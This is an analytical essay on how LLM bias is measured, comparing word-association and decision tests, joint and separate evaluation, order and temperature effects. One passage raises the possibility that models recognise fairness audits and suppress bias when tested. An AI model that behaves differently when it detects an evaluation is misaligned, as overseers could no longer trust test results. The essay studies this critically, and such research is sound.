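In the LLM Word Association Test, the prompt gives a model two labels, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words. Half the words might be about weddings and half about offices. The model writes one of the names beside each word, and the printed formula turns the result into a score:

bias = (Julia's wedding words / all Julia's words) + (Ben's office words / all Ben's words) − 1

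The score runs from −1, if every word goes against the stereotype, to 1, if every word goes with it. In the article's example, Julia gets 3 of the 7 wedding words and Ben gets 6 of the 7 office words. Julia also gets the other office word and Ben gets the other four wedding words, so the score is 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35.

The article gives 0.29, which is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1. This calculation divides by the number of words of each kind, as Apsel and Jones do when they score their tests, whereas the printed formula divides by the number of words each name received. The two methods agree whenever both names receive the same number of words, but they can otherwise differ greatly. If a model wrote "Ben" beside all fourteen words, dividing by the number of words of each kind would give 0/7 + 7/7 − 1 = 0, while the printed formula would divide zero by zero. It is unclear which method produced the published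 scores.

The second method is also easier to recognise as a difference score. Julia received 3/7 of the wedding words and 1/7 of the office words, a difference of 2/7, or 0.29. A general preference for writing "Julia" would raise both shares, so it would cancel out in the difference.

With the original wording, the average score across all models and stereotypes was 0.24. Larger models generally scored higher. Claude 3 Opus averaged 0.41, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet 0.39, and the smallest Llama model 0.03. Among the stereotypes, skin tone had the highest average (0.78), followed by race with the labels "black" and "white" (0.71) and disability (0.63). The average for gender and science was 0.30. For sexual orientation it was −0.12, meaning models tended to give the pleasant words to the gay label.

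*Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations* reports bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, including a small bias against names of African origin. Its supplement reports only 15 to 17 consistent biases, depending on the wording. For African American surnames, the average score was slightly below zero with all four wordings in the main tests, although it had been above zero for all six models in the pilot. The very high race scores therefore come from the words "black" and "white", which have other meanings. Surnames may be too weak a cue, since one of those representing Black people was Johnson, which many White Americans share.

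### The decision test

The LLM Relative Decision Test asks a model to write short profiles of two people and then assign each person one of two roles. In one prompt, Julia and Ben are a young married couple, and the model decides who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. In another, a Black and a White preschooler enter a drawing competition, and the model decides who should draw "painful" and who should draw "joyful". Bai and colleagues chose decisions that nobody would find shocking on their own. They made the decisions relative, following Kurdi and colleagues' meta-analysis.

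The score is the share of decisions that give the marginalised person the role the stereotype predicts, so 50% means no bias. With the original wording, the average was 65%. Hiring decisions were among the most biased. Models gave the lower-status job to the Black applicant 72% of the time and to the Asian applicant 78% of the time. These prompts described one applicant as having a strong "African" or "Asian" accent and the other as having a strong "English" one, whereas the pilot had used names. Women got the family-related workshop 74% of the time. On sexual orientation, the result again went against the stereotype, at 43%.

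Models declined to answer about 20% of the decision prompts but none of the word tests. Unlike the word scores, the decision scores didn't rise with model size. Claude 3 Sonnet had the highest decision score, at 72%.

One check in the supplement comes close to directly comparing single-valued and comparative measures. Bai and colleagues ran GPT-4's word lists, profiles and decisions through an automatic moderation tool, which rates each text for categories such as harassment, hate and violence. It flagged about 3% of the word lists about race, and the only decisions it flagged were about 3% of those on sexual orientation. The tool flagged almost nothing, while comparing the same outputs from the same task revealed a pattern. However, the tool is designed to detect abuse, and suggesting that Ben lead a management workshop isn't abusive. The check shows that a toxicity score is the wrong way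 to measure this kind of bias, but it doesn't show that every single-valued score would fail.

### From word lists to decisions

Bai and colleagues also wanted to know whether the word test predicts decisions. They combined the two tasks in one prompt, so that GPT-4 first sorted the words, then wrote the profiles, then assigned the roles. This gave 617 pairs of word scores and decisions. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a stereotyped decision change with the word score:

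log-odds of a stereotyped decision = 0.457 + 0.986 × word score

The coefficient b = 0.986 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.753 to 1.219. Each extra point on the word score therefore multiplies the odds of a stereotyped decision by e^0.986, or 2.68. The article says that the "chance" rises by about 2.68, which makes the effect sound larger than it is. According to the equation, GPT-4 would make the stereotyped decision 37% of the time after a perfectly counter-stereotypical word score of −1, 61% of the time after a score of 0, and 81% of the time after a score of 1.

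That is a much stronger link than the one between the IAT and human behaviour, but the study's design makes a strong link more likely. Each decision used the same groups and often the same words as the word test, and GPT-4's own list was still in the prompt. It may have given Julia the wedding workshop to match its earlier pairing of "Julia" with "wedding". The regression also pools all the stereotypes. If some stereotypes produce high word scores and many biased decisions while others produce neither, word scores and decisions would be related overall even if they were unrelated within each stereotype.

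A smaller experiment with Meta's Llama 3 8B gave a similar coefficient, 0.95, but with only 133 usable responses the interval ran from 0.09 to 1.81.

The researchers compared the word test with one other predictor, a score based on word vectors from a separate OpenAI model. Across single prompts, the word test correlated with decisions at 0.35 and the vector score at 0.19. Both predictors compare two groups, and the researchers didn't test a score for one group. The experiment therefore shows that one comparative score predicts a closely matched comparative decision, but not that comparative scores predict a model's behaviour better than single-group scores do.

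### What the older benchmarks already compared

The article opens with three existing benchmarks on which GPT-4 looked unbiased. Two of them compare groups, so a lack of comparison can't be why those two missed the bias. BOLD has a model continue texts about people from different groups, and the researcher compares the sentiment of the continuations. 70 Decisions asks yes-or-no questions about one person at a time, and the researcher compares how often each group gets a yes. The third, BBQ, is the question-answering test on which GPT-4 often replied that it lacked the information.

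| Test | How GPT-4 met the groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BOLD | Separately | Average sentiment of 0.34 for women and 0.29 for men; 0.24 for African Americans and 0.25 for European Americans |
| 70 Decisions | Separately | Yes for 91% of Black and 89% of White people when the prompt stated race |
| BBQ | Together, with "not enough info" allowed | "Not enough info" on 98% of the questions that the text left open |
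| Word Association Test | Together, with a label required for each word | Average score of 0.39 |
| Relative Decision Test | Together, with a role for each person | 65% of decisions followed the stereotype |

In BOLD and 70 Decisions, GPT-4 judged each group separately and the researcher compared the results afterwards. Both tests therefore yield comparison-value metrics, yet they showed very little bias. The new tests added joint evaluation and removed the neutral answer that BBQ allows.

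The new tests also changed the content of the questions, pairing each group with both favourable and unfavourable roles taken from a particular stereotype. GPT-4's better results on the older benchmarks might therefore be due as much to the content of their questions as to the way they presented the groups. Separating these explanations requires keeping the new tests' roles but asking about one person at a time.

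### The same decisions about one person at a time

Bai and colleagues did this in a follow-up experiment with GPT-4. The model wrote a profile of either Ben or Julia and then answered yes or no when asked whether that person should lead, for example, the workshop on home. Other prompts covered the other combinations of person and role, and the researchers repeated the procedure for all 21 stereotypes. The average rates of yes answers were as follows.

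| | Favourable role | Unfavourable role | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-marginalised group** | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| **Marginalised group** | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.12 |

The researchers describe GPT-4 as less biased here, though "still not perfectly unbiased". The stereotype appears in the unfavourable column, where GPT-4 was much more likely to give roles to marginalised people. The favourable column alone would suggest a slight preference for marginalised groups.

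One can rescore the experiment as a contrast by subtracting the lower difference in the table from the upper one:

(0.93 − 0.59) − (0.97 − 0.85) = 0.22

This double difference would be zero if the choice of role affected both groups equally. It was 0.22, which means GPT-4 favoured the stereotyped pairings even though the questions were separate and it never had to choose between two people. Reading each rate on its own hides this pattern.

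The gender and science results depend heavily on the choice of score. The article reports that GPT-4 answered yes to women studying science 91% of the time, and presents this as a clear improvement on the joint task. A heatmap in the supplement gives the other three rates.

| | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|
| **Men** | 18% | 5% |
| **Women** | 91% | 100% |

The 91% looks reassuring on its own. Comparing men and women on science gives a gap of 73 percentage points in favour of women, which would look like severe discrimination against men. The double difference is (0.18 − 0.05) − (0.91 − 1.00) = 0.22, which matches the overall average by coincidence. It suggests a modest stereotype linking men with science and women with the humanities.

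All three figures are correct. A man hoping for encouragement to take any class at all would care most about the 18%. The double difference comes closest to the stereotype the test was meant to measure, but it depends on treating a rise from 5% to 18% as comparable to one from 91% to 100%. It also hides the strangest result, that GPT-4 nearly always said no to men. GPT-4 also wrote the profiles, so it may have described the men as uninterested in either subject.

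### Joint and separate results on one scale

The double difference also makes it possible to compare this experiment with the joint task. When GPT-4 has to give each person one role, a single share p, the share of stereotyped decisions, fixes all four rates. The non-marginalised person gets the favourable role with probability p and the unfavourable one with probability 1 − p, and for the marginalised person it is the other way round. The double difference is then:

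[p − (1 − p)] − [(1 − p) − p] = 4p − 2

The scale for the joint task runs from −2 to 2, as it does for separate questions. GPT-4's average of 65% in the joint task corresponds to about 0.61, nearly three times the 0.22 from separate questions. Joint evaluation therefore produced a stronger pattern on average, but the results differed greatly between topics. The joint figures below come from GPT-4's decisions with the original wording.

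| Topic | Stereotyped choices in the joint task | Double difference, joint | Double difference, separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, Black and White applicants | 84% | 1.36 | 0.04 |
| Hiring, Asian and White applicants | 80% | 1.20 | 0.08 |
| Gender and career | 86% | 1.44 | 0.37 |
| Gender and science | 76% | 1.04 | 0.22 |
| Age | 86% | 1.44 | 0.87 |
| Disability | 56% | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Weight | 22% | −1.12 | 0.75 |
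| All 21 topics | 65% | 0.61 | 0.22 |

The hiring results fit the claim that comparison reveals more bias. When GPT-4 was asked about each applicant separately, it approved at least 96% in the test with Black and White applicants and at least 92% in the test with Asian and White applicants, which left hardly any room for a difference between groups. When asked to divide two jobs between a Black and a White applicant, it gave the Black applicant the lower-status job 84% of the time.

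For disability, the separate questions revealed more bias than the joint task. When asked separately, GPT-4 always approved a disabled person for workshops on unpleasant topics such as "agony" and never approved a non-disabled person for them, while it approved both for the pleasant topics. In the joint task, it followed the stereotype in 56% of choices, which is indistinguishable from chance with only 50 runs. For weight, the two methods gave opposite results. GPT-4 usually gave the unpleasant film to the thin actress when it assigned films to both actresses together, but when asked about one actress at a time, it approved the fat actress for such films every time and the thin one only a quarter of the time. A researcher who used only the joint task would have found little bias about disability and concluded that GPT-4 was biased against thin people.

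Disability, age, weight and mental illness account for about 70% of the total behind the average of 0.22. For most of the race and religion topics, the separate double difference was close to zero. The pattern therefore holds on average and for several topics when the questions are asked separately, but not for every topic.

The separate questions also came after a comparison. In the supplement's example prompt, GPT-4 still begins with the word test, sorting words between Ben and Julia, and then writes a profile of only one of them. This earlier comparison may have strengthened the stereotype in its yes-or-no answers. The sample was probably small as well. Many of the rates are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests about sixteen answers for each. A clean version of the experiment would drop the word test and use many more runs.

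Bai and colleagues suggest that alignment training might explain why GPT-4 was more biased in relative decisions, since people's choices between answers may have amplified relative biases that the model had already learned. They did not test this. It isn't obvious why training on comparisons between answers should affect comparisons between people. For hiring, a simpler possible explanation is that a model that accepts every candidate can't show a preference until it has to give one of them the worse job.

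### Newer models, with and without reasoning

Later studies have mostly repeated the word test without comparing it with separate questions. They can show whether the associations persist in newer models, but they provide less evidence about whether a comparative test is needed to find them.

Bai and colleagues tested GPT-4o when OpenAI released it in May 2024 and saw very little improvement over GPT-4. Instructing GPT-4 to treat people from different groups equally worked better, lowering its average from 0.40 to 0.24.

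Apsel and Jones used fifteen of the 21 stereotypes, chosen because they had shown consistent bias before. Averaging the 2024 scores over the same fifteen allows a comparison between generations, but only a rough one, because the two studies may have used different versions of the formula.

| Family | 2024 study | Newer model, standard | Newer model, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4: 0.55 | GPT-4.1: 0.41 | o3: 0.13 |
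| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus: 0.58 | Claude Opus 4.1: 0.59 | Claude Opus 4.1: 0.18 |
| Meta | Llama 2 70B: 0.34 | Llama 3.3 70B: 0.46 | Llama 3.3 70B: 0.46 |

Without reasoning, the newer models show no general decline in bias. The large drops with reasoning occur only in the OpenAI and Anthropic models. Llama had no built-in reasoning, so Apsel and Jones could only instruct it to think step by step. Across the models, reasoning reduced bias most on race and guilt, followed by gender and career, and had almost no effect on skin tone or weight. Apsel and Jones point out that "dark", "light", "fat" and "thin" have many uses unrelated to people, so a model may not associate them with stereotypes.

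The word test can be used to look for bias that a model's polite answers may hide. But if the model recognises the stereotype and corrects for it, the joint task loses its advantage. A low score could then mean either that the association has gone or that the model has become better at recognising the test.

In *Investigating Implicit Bias in Large Language Models*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2024) ran both the word test and the decision test on more than fifty models, including OpenAI's first reasoning models. They work at Enkrypt AI, which sells AI safety tools. On the word test, o1-preview scored 29%, the smaller o1-mini 60% and GPT-4o 67%. On the decision test, they scored 57%, 85% and 96% respectively. Here too, reasoning was associated with lower scores in some models more than in others.

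These percentages are not comparable with the earlier scores because Kumar and colleagues reduced each word score to +1, 0 or −1 according to its direction before averaging. Their method therefore measures how consistently a model leans one way, but not how far it leans. A model that always gave Julia 4 of 7 wedding words and Ben 4 of 7 office words would score 0.14 by the original method but 100% by theirs, the same percentage as a model that always sorted every word by stereotype.

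A score of zero on decisions is also ambiguous, because any answer without a clear assignment counts as 0. Google's Gemma 2 27B scored exactly 0%, the lowest of any model, but it may have made balanced decisions or failed to make any.

### Whether comparison explains the gap

Two further studies found that models looked much more biased on a word test than on direct questions. The direct questions in both studies also involved two groups, although the results are sometimes read as evidence for comparative measures.

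*Explicit vs. Implicit* tested six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the indirect part, a model saw the sentence "[blank] is good as [blank] is bad" and ten names, five typical of each group, and chose two names for the blanks. In the direct part, the same sentence named the groups, and the model said how much it agreed. Stereotyping was strong in the indirect part and mild in the direct part. Both parts compared the two groups, so comparison can't explain the difference. The most likely cause is whether the sentence named the groups.

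The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because some of it would appear even in a model with no associations. The score is the share of responses that match the stereotype, without subtracting those that go against it. A model that picked two of the ten names at random would match the stereotype 5/10 × 5/9 = 28% of the time, and it would score zero in the direct part if it disagreed with every statement there.

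Liang and Mahmoud (2025), in *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 the word test and questions from BBQ in English, Chinese, Arabic, French and Spanish. Age showed the most bias on the word test, with scores above 0.75 in every language and close to 1 in Arabic. It showed the least bias on the BBQ questions whose text left the answer open, and its score there in Arabic was −0.10, slightly against the stereotype. English scores were fairly low on BBQ but high on the word test. French scores on the word test were below 0.1 for both gender and religion.

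BBQ questions also concern people from different groups, so the absence of a comparison can't explain the low scores for age. The tests differ in whether the model may decline to choose and in what it is asked about. The word test for age pairs "old" and "young" with unpleasant and pleasant words, which have plenty of associations outside judgements of people. Liang and Mahmoud used machine translation throughout and acknowledge that it can shift meanings, so the differences between languages may partly come from the translated word lists.

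### Separate ratings in the Straattaal study

The study of Straattaal by Oldenhof and colleagues comes closest to pairing a joint task with a separate one in recent models. In the joint task, each model matched words with names as the forty Dutch speakers had done, but with 75 Straattaal words and their standard equivalents. In the other task, it rated each variety separately on scales from 0 to 100, such as "without migration background" to "with migration background". The researchers then subtracted one rating from the other. They call this a relative rating task, but the model never has to choose between the varieties, so it is a separate evaluation with a difference score. They set the models to reason as little as possible.

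| Model | Word test, −1 to 1 | Difference between separate ratings on migration background |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.87 | 50 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 | 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 34 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.55 | 44 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.48 | −2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.41 | 41 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.05 | −18 |

Five of the seven models rated Straattaal at least 34 points closer to "with migration background" than standard Dutch, similar to the 45-point difference in human ratings. In those models, a researcher could find the association without forcing a choice. The exception is Gemma 3 12B, which had a clearly positive word score but showed no difference in its separate ratings, so only the joint task revealed the association.

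The models' word choices correlated at 0.58 with their direct ratings, across models and the perspectives they had to adopt (a Straattaal speaker, a non-speaker or neither). In people, scores on a conventional IAT correlated at only 0.19 with the same kind of ratings. The models' word choices therefore seem to add less information beyond the direct ratings than the IAT does in people.

When the word test prompt explicitly named the varieties and the ethnic groups, scores rose by 0.36 on average. If training had suppressed the stereotype, explicit labels would be expected to lower the scores. But the link between Straattaal and migrant communities largely reflects the variety's actual origins, so there may have been nothing to suppress. For a stereotype that alignment training does target, such as one linking race and criminality, the separate ratings might have shown no difference while the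 word test still did. Oldenhof and colleagues did not test such a stereotype, which is where joint evaluation would be most useful.

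## Whether choosing side by side exposes bias, creates it or hides it

On average, GPT-4 followed stereotypes more when it chose between two people than when it judged one at a time. Research on human employers suggests the opposite. In the best-known experiment, employers who saw a man and a woman together relied mostly on the candidates' scores, while employers who saw only one candidate were influenced by gender. The two findings are compatible because the effect of comparing candidates depends on how they differ. Choosing side by side can also introduce other effects, such as a preference for whoever comes first, and these can be larger than the bias being studied.

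### What a comparison makes easier to judge

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the bigger one, but among students who saw only one, those shown the dictionary in good condition tended to offer more. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect.

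According to the evaluability hypothesis, attributes that are hard to judge on their own count for more when people see two options together, and attributes that are easy to judge count for less. Hsee tested this by asking students to imagine hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. Candidate A had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in KY. Candidate B had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. The students attended the same university as the candidates, so they knew what the grades meant but had little idea how many programs was a lot. As predicted, A received higher salary offers than B when each student saw only one candidate, and students who saw both offered more to B, although this second difference was not quite significant.

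A stereotype can work like the torn cover. An employer may not know how good a test result is, but may already have a view about women and mathematics. *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman, 2012; journal version 2016) tested whether seeing two candidates together would weaken such views. Students first did two rounds of either a maths task (adding two-digit numbers) or a verbal task (finding words in a grid). Men and women did about equally well on both.

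Other participants then played employers. They saw a person's gender and first-round score, and earned a dollar for each correct answer their hire gave in the second round. In separate evaluation, an employer saw one person, who had scored 9 or 10. In joint evaluation, an employer saw a man and a woman, one of whom had scored 9 and the other 10. In both conditions, the employer could instead hire someone at random from a pool with an average score of 10. These are two of the results for the maths task.

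| | Hired when seen alone | Hired when seen with the other |
|---|---|---|
| Woman who scored 10 | 44% | 57% |
| Man who scored 9 | 65% | 3% |

Employers choosing at random would have hired each person 50% of the time in separate evaluation and 33% of the time in joint evaluation. Across both tasks, about 51% of employers hired the weaker performer in separate evaluation, compared with about 8% in joint evaluation. A smaller experiment suggests that the employers held mistaken beliefs rather than a dislike of either group. In that experiment, employers who saw one person and already knew that person's second-round score hired women for the maths task about as often as men.

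The experiment gives stronger evidence that joint evaluation increased the influence of scores than that it reduced the influence of gender. In a regression that included both effects, the influence of the score was about 40 percentage points larger in joint evaluation, far more than chance would explain. The influence of the stereotype was about 15 points smaller, which chance could explain. Evaluability also fits the design only loosely, because employers knew the pool's average in both conditions, so a score of 9 was never as hard to interpret as 70 programs in KY. Bohnet and colleagues suggest instead that people reason more carefully when they compare, or that the second person's score gives them more evidence against the stereotype.

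### Merit or group

In Bohnet and colleagues' joint condition, one person always had the higher score, so employers had a good reason unrelated to gender for choosing that person. Researchers who test models for bias usually match the candidates instead, so neither is better and group is one of the few things left to choose by. Comparison should therefore reduce bias when candidates clearly differ in merit, and might increase it when they don't. The experiment didn't test the second case, because no employer saw two people with the same score.

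Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested nine models on pairs of CVs with unequal and equal qualifications. They wrote CVs to fit real job advertisements, then made stronger and weaker versions by adding or removing up to three qualifications. For equal pairs, they reworded a CV and gave each copy signs of a different race or gender. The models could choose a candidate or decline to choose.

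When one candidate was better qualified, models overrated candidates of different races and genders at similar rates. When the candidates were equally qualified and their CVs mentioned awards or memberships that revealed their group, the models chose White men over their rivals 14% of the time, compared with an average of 24% for the other groups. This fits the idea that group matters more when candidates are equally qualified, although here the preference was against White men. These awards and memberships may explain some of the gap, since one example was an award from a national association of professionals from the candidate's own group, which would look odd on a White man's CV.

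### CVs judged alone and in pairs

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026; preprint 2025) provides the clearest comparison of the two tasks. Rozado gave 22 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and told them to choose the better candidate. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped, so differences between the CVs cancelled out. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. All 22 models favoured women, and women were preferred in all 70 professions. When the CVs also stated the candidate's gender, the figure rose to 58.9%.

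A model that judged only the content of the CVs would pick the same CV both times, so it would choose the woman once and the man once. A figure of 56.9% means that the share of pairs in which the model chose the woman both times was about 14 percentage points higher than the share in which it chose the man both times.

Rozado also had the models rate each CV alone from 1 to 10. Women's CVs scored slightly higher on average (a Cohen's d of 0.09), but the difference was not significant for any single model. The contrast with the pairwise result looks starker than it is, because that result is a percentage and the rating difference is an effect size. If ratings followed a normal curve, a d of 0.09 would put the woman ahead in roughly 52% to 54% of pairs, depending on which standard deviation Rozado used. On that scale, choosing in pairs made an existing small preference two or three times as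 large, rather than creating one.

Three studies make similar comparisons with other groups and newer models. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models judge requests for money to cover rent, medical bills or education, rating some one at a time and ranking others side by side. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) gave nine fairly small models CVs that differed only in a section on activities and interests, which hinted at an ethnic background. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage to see whether a reversal that Lukk had reported would appear in other fields. Vohra and Ravikiran settled on their main test before collecting any data.

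| Study | Judged alone | Judged side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Rozado | Women's CVs rated slightly higher (d = 0.09) | Woman chosen 56.9% of the time |
| Lukk | Black claimants rated 0.09 points higher than White claimants, on a scale from 1 to 5 | Asian claimants ranked 0.067 of a place lower than White claimants |
| Chen and Xiao | Minority and Anglo candidates within 0.13 points of each other, out of 100 | Selection ratio of 0.39 without ties; with ties allowed, at least 94% ties in seven of nine models |
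| Vohra and Ravikiran, hiring | Black applicants rated 0.047 points higher than White applicants, on a scale from 1 to 5 | Black and White applicants within 0.01 of a place of each other, with ties allowed |

Lukk concludes that the format of a test can change the direction of bias, since the models favoured minority claimants in ratings and penalised some of them in rankings. But the advantage and the penalty in the table are for different groups. As Vohra and Ravikiran point out, Lukk found no ranking penalty for Black claimants. Their own study found no reversal in any of the three fields, though they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as Lukk's only in hiring, not in lending or triage. When they reran Lukk's requests on their five models, both gaps were in the same direction as before, but neither was distinguishable from zero.

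The largest side-by-side gaps in the table come from tasks in which the model had to pick a winner. The best evidence that this requirement matters comes from Chen and Xiao, who gave the same models the same pairs with and without the option of a tie. Without that option, a comparison with Anglo candidates produced a selection ratio of 0.39, which is far below the usual minimum of 0.8 and looks like severe discrimination. When ties were allowed, most models almost never expressed a preference.

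Comparison can also hide bias. Lukk had models divide $10,000 between several claimants. When the requests were identical except for the names, the models mostly split the money equally, and the gap between racial groups was $36. When the requests also described different situations, which made the test less obvious, the gap was $121. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models tied every set of applications that differed only in the name. When asked what such a task was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, but only 2% of the time when the applications also differed in quality. The models may therefore have recognised the test and avoided showing bias. But they also tied every set that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so they may just have treated otherwise identical applications as equal.

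### The candidate who comes first

Any side-by-side task has to present one candidate first. The models Rozado tested chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time, a preference about twice as large as the one for women. Of the 22 models, 21 favoured the first candidate and one favoured the second. The models Chen and Xiao tested also overwhelmingly chose the first candidate when they couldn't declare a tie. When Vohra and Ravikiran had models rank four candidates, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 of a place. That is about twice the largest effect of race or gender on the same rankings, though the difference between the two effects was within the margin of error.

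The order effect does not always run in the same direction. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) gave four models pairs in which one CV was clearly stronger, and all four picked the stronger CV more often when it came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, picked it less than half the time when it came first. The models could also declare a tie, so Roy and colleagues' inference that the weaker CV won more often in that order doesn't follow. With four CVs, the strongest did best when it was listed last. A correction based on Rozado's results would have made these models' choices worse, so researchers have to measure the effect of order for each model and task.

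Labels can have the same effect as position. In one experiment, Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" for every man and "Candidate B" for every woman. The models chose A 52.3% of the time, which would look like a slight preference for men, although nothing in the CVs revealed the candidates' gender. When Rozado alternated the labels, the models chose men and women equally often.

### What studies of models as judges add

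Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, and they face the same choice between scoring answers singly and comparing them in pairs. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) argues that pairwise comparison is simpler than absolute scoring and more likely to produce agreement among human judges. But Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that models favoured long-winded and authoritative answers more strongly when comparing pairs than when scoring each answer alone.

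In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two answers a model preferred, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The model changed its preference about 35% of the time when it compared the answers in pairs, but only 9% of the time when it scored them separately. In another test, both answers followed their formatting instructions perfectly, so neither deserved to win. When models scored the answers separately, they gave both the same score 85% to 93% of the time, but they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons.

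Single scores may be stable partly because of the scale. A judge that gives most answers the same mark will rarely change its preference, whether the change in an answer is trivial or important. It is somewhat reassuring that when Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a CV or added three preferred ones, scores from 0 to 100 reflected the change more reliably than a five-point scale or a yes-or-no decision.

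These studies suggest another explanation for Rozado's result. If comparing in pairs amplifies any small difference, a name might sway a choice for the same reason that a confident tone does. In Rozado's study, adding pronouns to one candidate's name raised that candidate's share of the choices to 53%, for men as well as women. Chen and Xiao's models preferred a CV with an activities section to the same CV without one, and did so most often when the section didn't hint at ethnicity. To show that a model responds to gender in particular, researchers also need pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the hobby in Vohra and Ravikiran's study. If the hobby changes as many choices as the name does, the test has mostly measured how easily small differences sway the model.

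### Whether a forced choice creates the bias

A preference can also look stronger than it is. Suppose the model in the school example must write either "Mary" or "James", and it gives "James" a probability of 0.52 and "Mary" 0.48. That small difference might reflect a stereotype, or only how common the names are.

The result depends on a setting called temperature, T, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words:

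share of choices for James = 0.52^(1/T) / (0.52^(1/T) + 0.48^(1/T))

At a temperature of 1, the model picks James 52% of the time. At 0.5 it picks him 54% of the time, and at 0.1, 69%. At a temperature of 0, it always picks James because his name is more likely. The gap between James and Mary grows from 4 percentage points to 100, although the model's underlying probabilities stay the same. Many researchers use a temperature of 0 because it makes results easier to repeat.

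The effect is this extreme only when nothing else varies. If James and Mary had different CVs each time, merit would decide most choices, and the lean would change only the close ones. Suppose differences in merit shift the log-odds of choosing James by a normally distributed amount with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A lean of 0.52 adds 0.08 to the log-odds, so James would win about 53% of the time, even at a temperature of 0. Closely matched candidates are therefore best for testing whether a lean exists, but they give the most misleading impression of its size.

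Separate yes-or-no questions can also distort the size of a bias, but often by understating it. If the probability of a "yes" is 0.90 for James and 0.86 for Mary, a model at a temperature of 0 approves both every time, so the gap disappears. Roy and colleagues saw a difference in merit disappear in a similar way. After they removed three required qualifications from a programmer's CV, MiniMax-M3's average score for it fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the CV every time because both versions were above its threshold for a yes. In a forced choice, the threshold is the point where the two candidates are equal, so even the smallest preference crosses it.

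The same thing can happen without showing the model two candidates at once. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) describes a test in which a model scores each CV alone and the researchers then declare the higher-scoring CV the winner. This removes the effect of order, but a candidate with 80.1 points still beats one with 80.0 outright. The objection therefore applies to any all-or-nothing decision, including a forced choice between two people.

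### Randomised order, an option to decline and measured probabilities

Putting each candidate first half the time stops a preference for the first position from looking like a preference for a group, but it can also hide a real one. Suppose the probability of "James" is 0.75 when he comes first and 0.29 when he comes second. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the first candidate, so it chooses James and Mary equally often and looks unbiased, even though the average probability of "James" is 0.52.

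A model that can decline to choose does not have to invent a preference. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties throughout because they consider a forced ranking of identical applications arbitrary except for the effect of position. The employers in Bohnet and colleagues' experiment could also decline, and 37% of those in joint evaluation turned down both people. This is another reason not to treat that experiment as the human equivalent of Rozado's.

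But a model that often declines may be bad at telling candidates apart. In Castleman and colleagues' study, Llama 3.3 70B correctly declined to choose in 96% of equal pairs for a software job, but when one candidate had a single extra qualification, it picked the better one only about half the time. Nearly all its mistakes were refusals to choose. A bias too weak to overcome this tendency to decline would not show up in the model's choices. Other models declined too rarely. Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 18% of the equal pairs, compared with 98% for GPT-5. Researchers should therefore report how often a model declines when one candidate is better.

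The most direct solution is to measure the probabilities themselves. Tripathi and colleagues recorded the probabilities of "A", "B" and a tie, with the answers in both orders. For James and Mary, this would give 52% instead of 100%. When a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities, researchers can estimate them by running the same prompt many times at a temperature of 1, though it would take about 2,500 runs to tell 52% from 50% with reasonable confidence. Reasoning models are harder to measure because their written reasoning has usually settled the choice by the time they name a candidate, so researchers would have to repeat the whole reasoning, not just the final answer.

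Despite these replies, the figure of 100% is still right in some settings. If a school made a model choose between equal candidates at a temperature of 0, James would get the job over Mary every time, even though the model leans towards him only slightly, at 52%. The 100% would describe the decisions of the school's system rather than the strength of the model's lean.

### Testing the task that the system performs

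Anyone deciding whether a system is fit to use should test it on the task it will perform, under the same settings. As Vohra and Ravikiran write, "An audit certifies the interface and wording it tests." Jessica Hullman makes a similar argument in *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a blog post about Bai and colleagues' work. Because a language model has no single purpose, it is easy to find some prompt that produces bias, so Hullman suggests asking how likely that kind of task is to come up in real use.

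If an employer's software scores each CV out of 100 and invites the ten best candidates to interview, a test for bias should score CVs one at a time with the same prompt and then compare who reaches the top ten. A gap of a tenth of a point would rarely matter except near the cut-off. If recruiters paste two CVs into a chatbot and ask which is better, the test should present CVs in pairs, in both orders, and allow a tie only if the recruiters would accept one. The candidates should also differ in merit about as much as real applicants do, since perfectly matched pairs exaggerate the effect of a slight preference.

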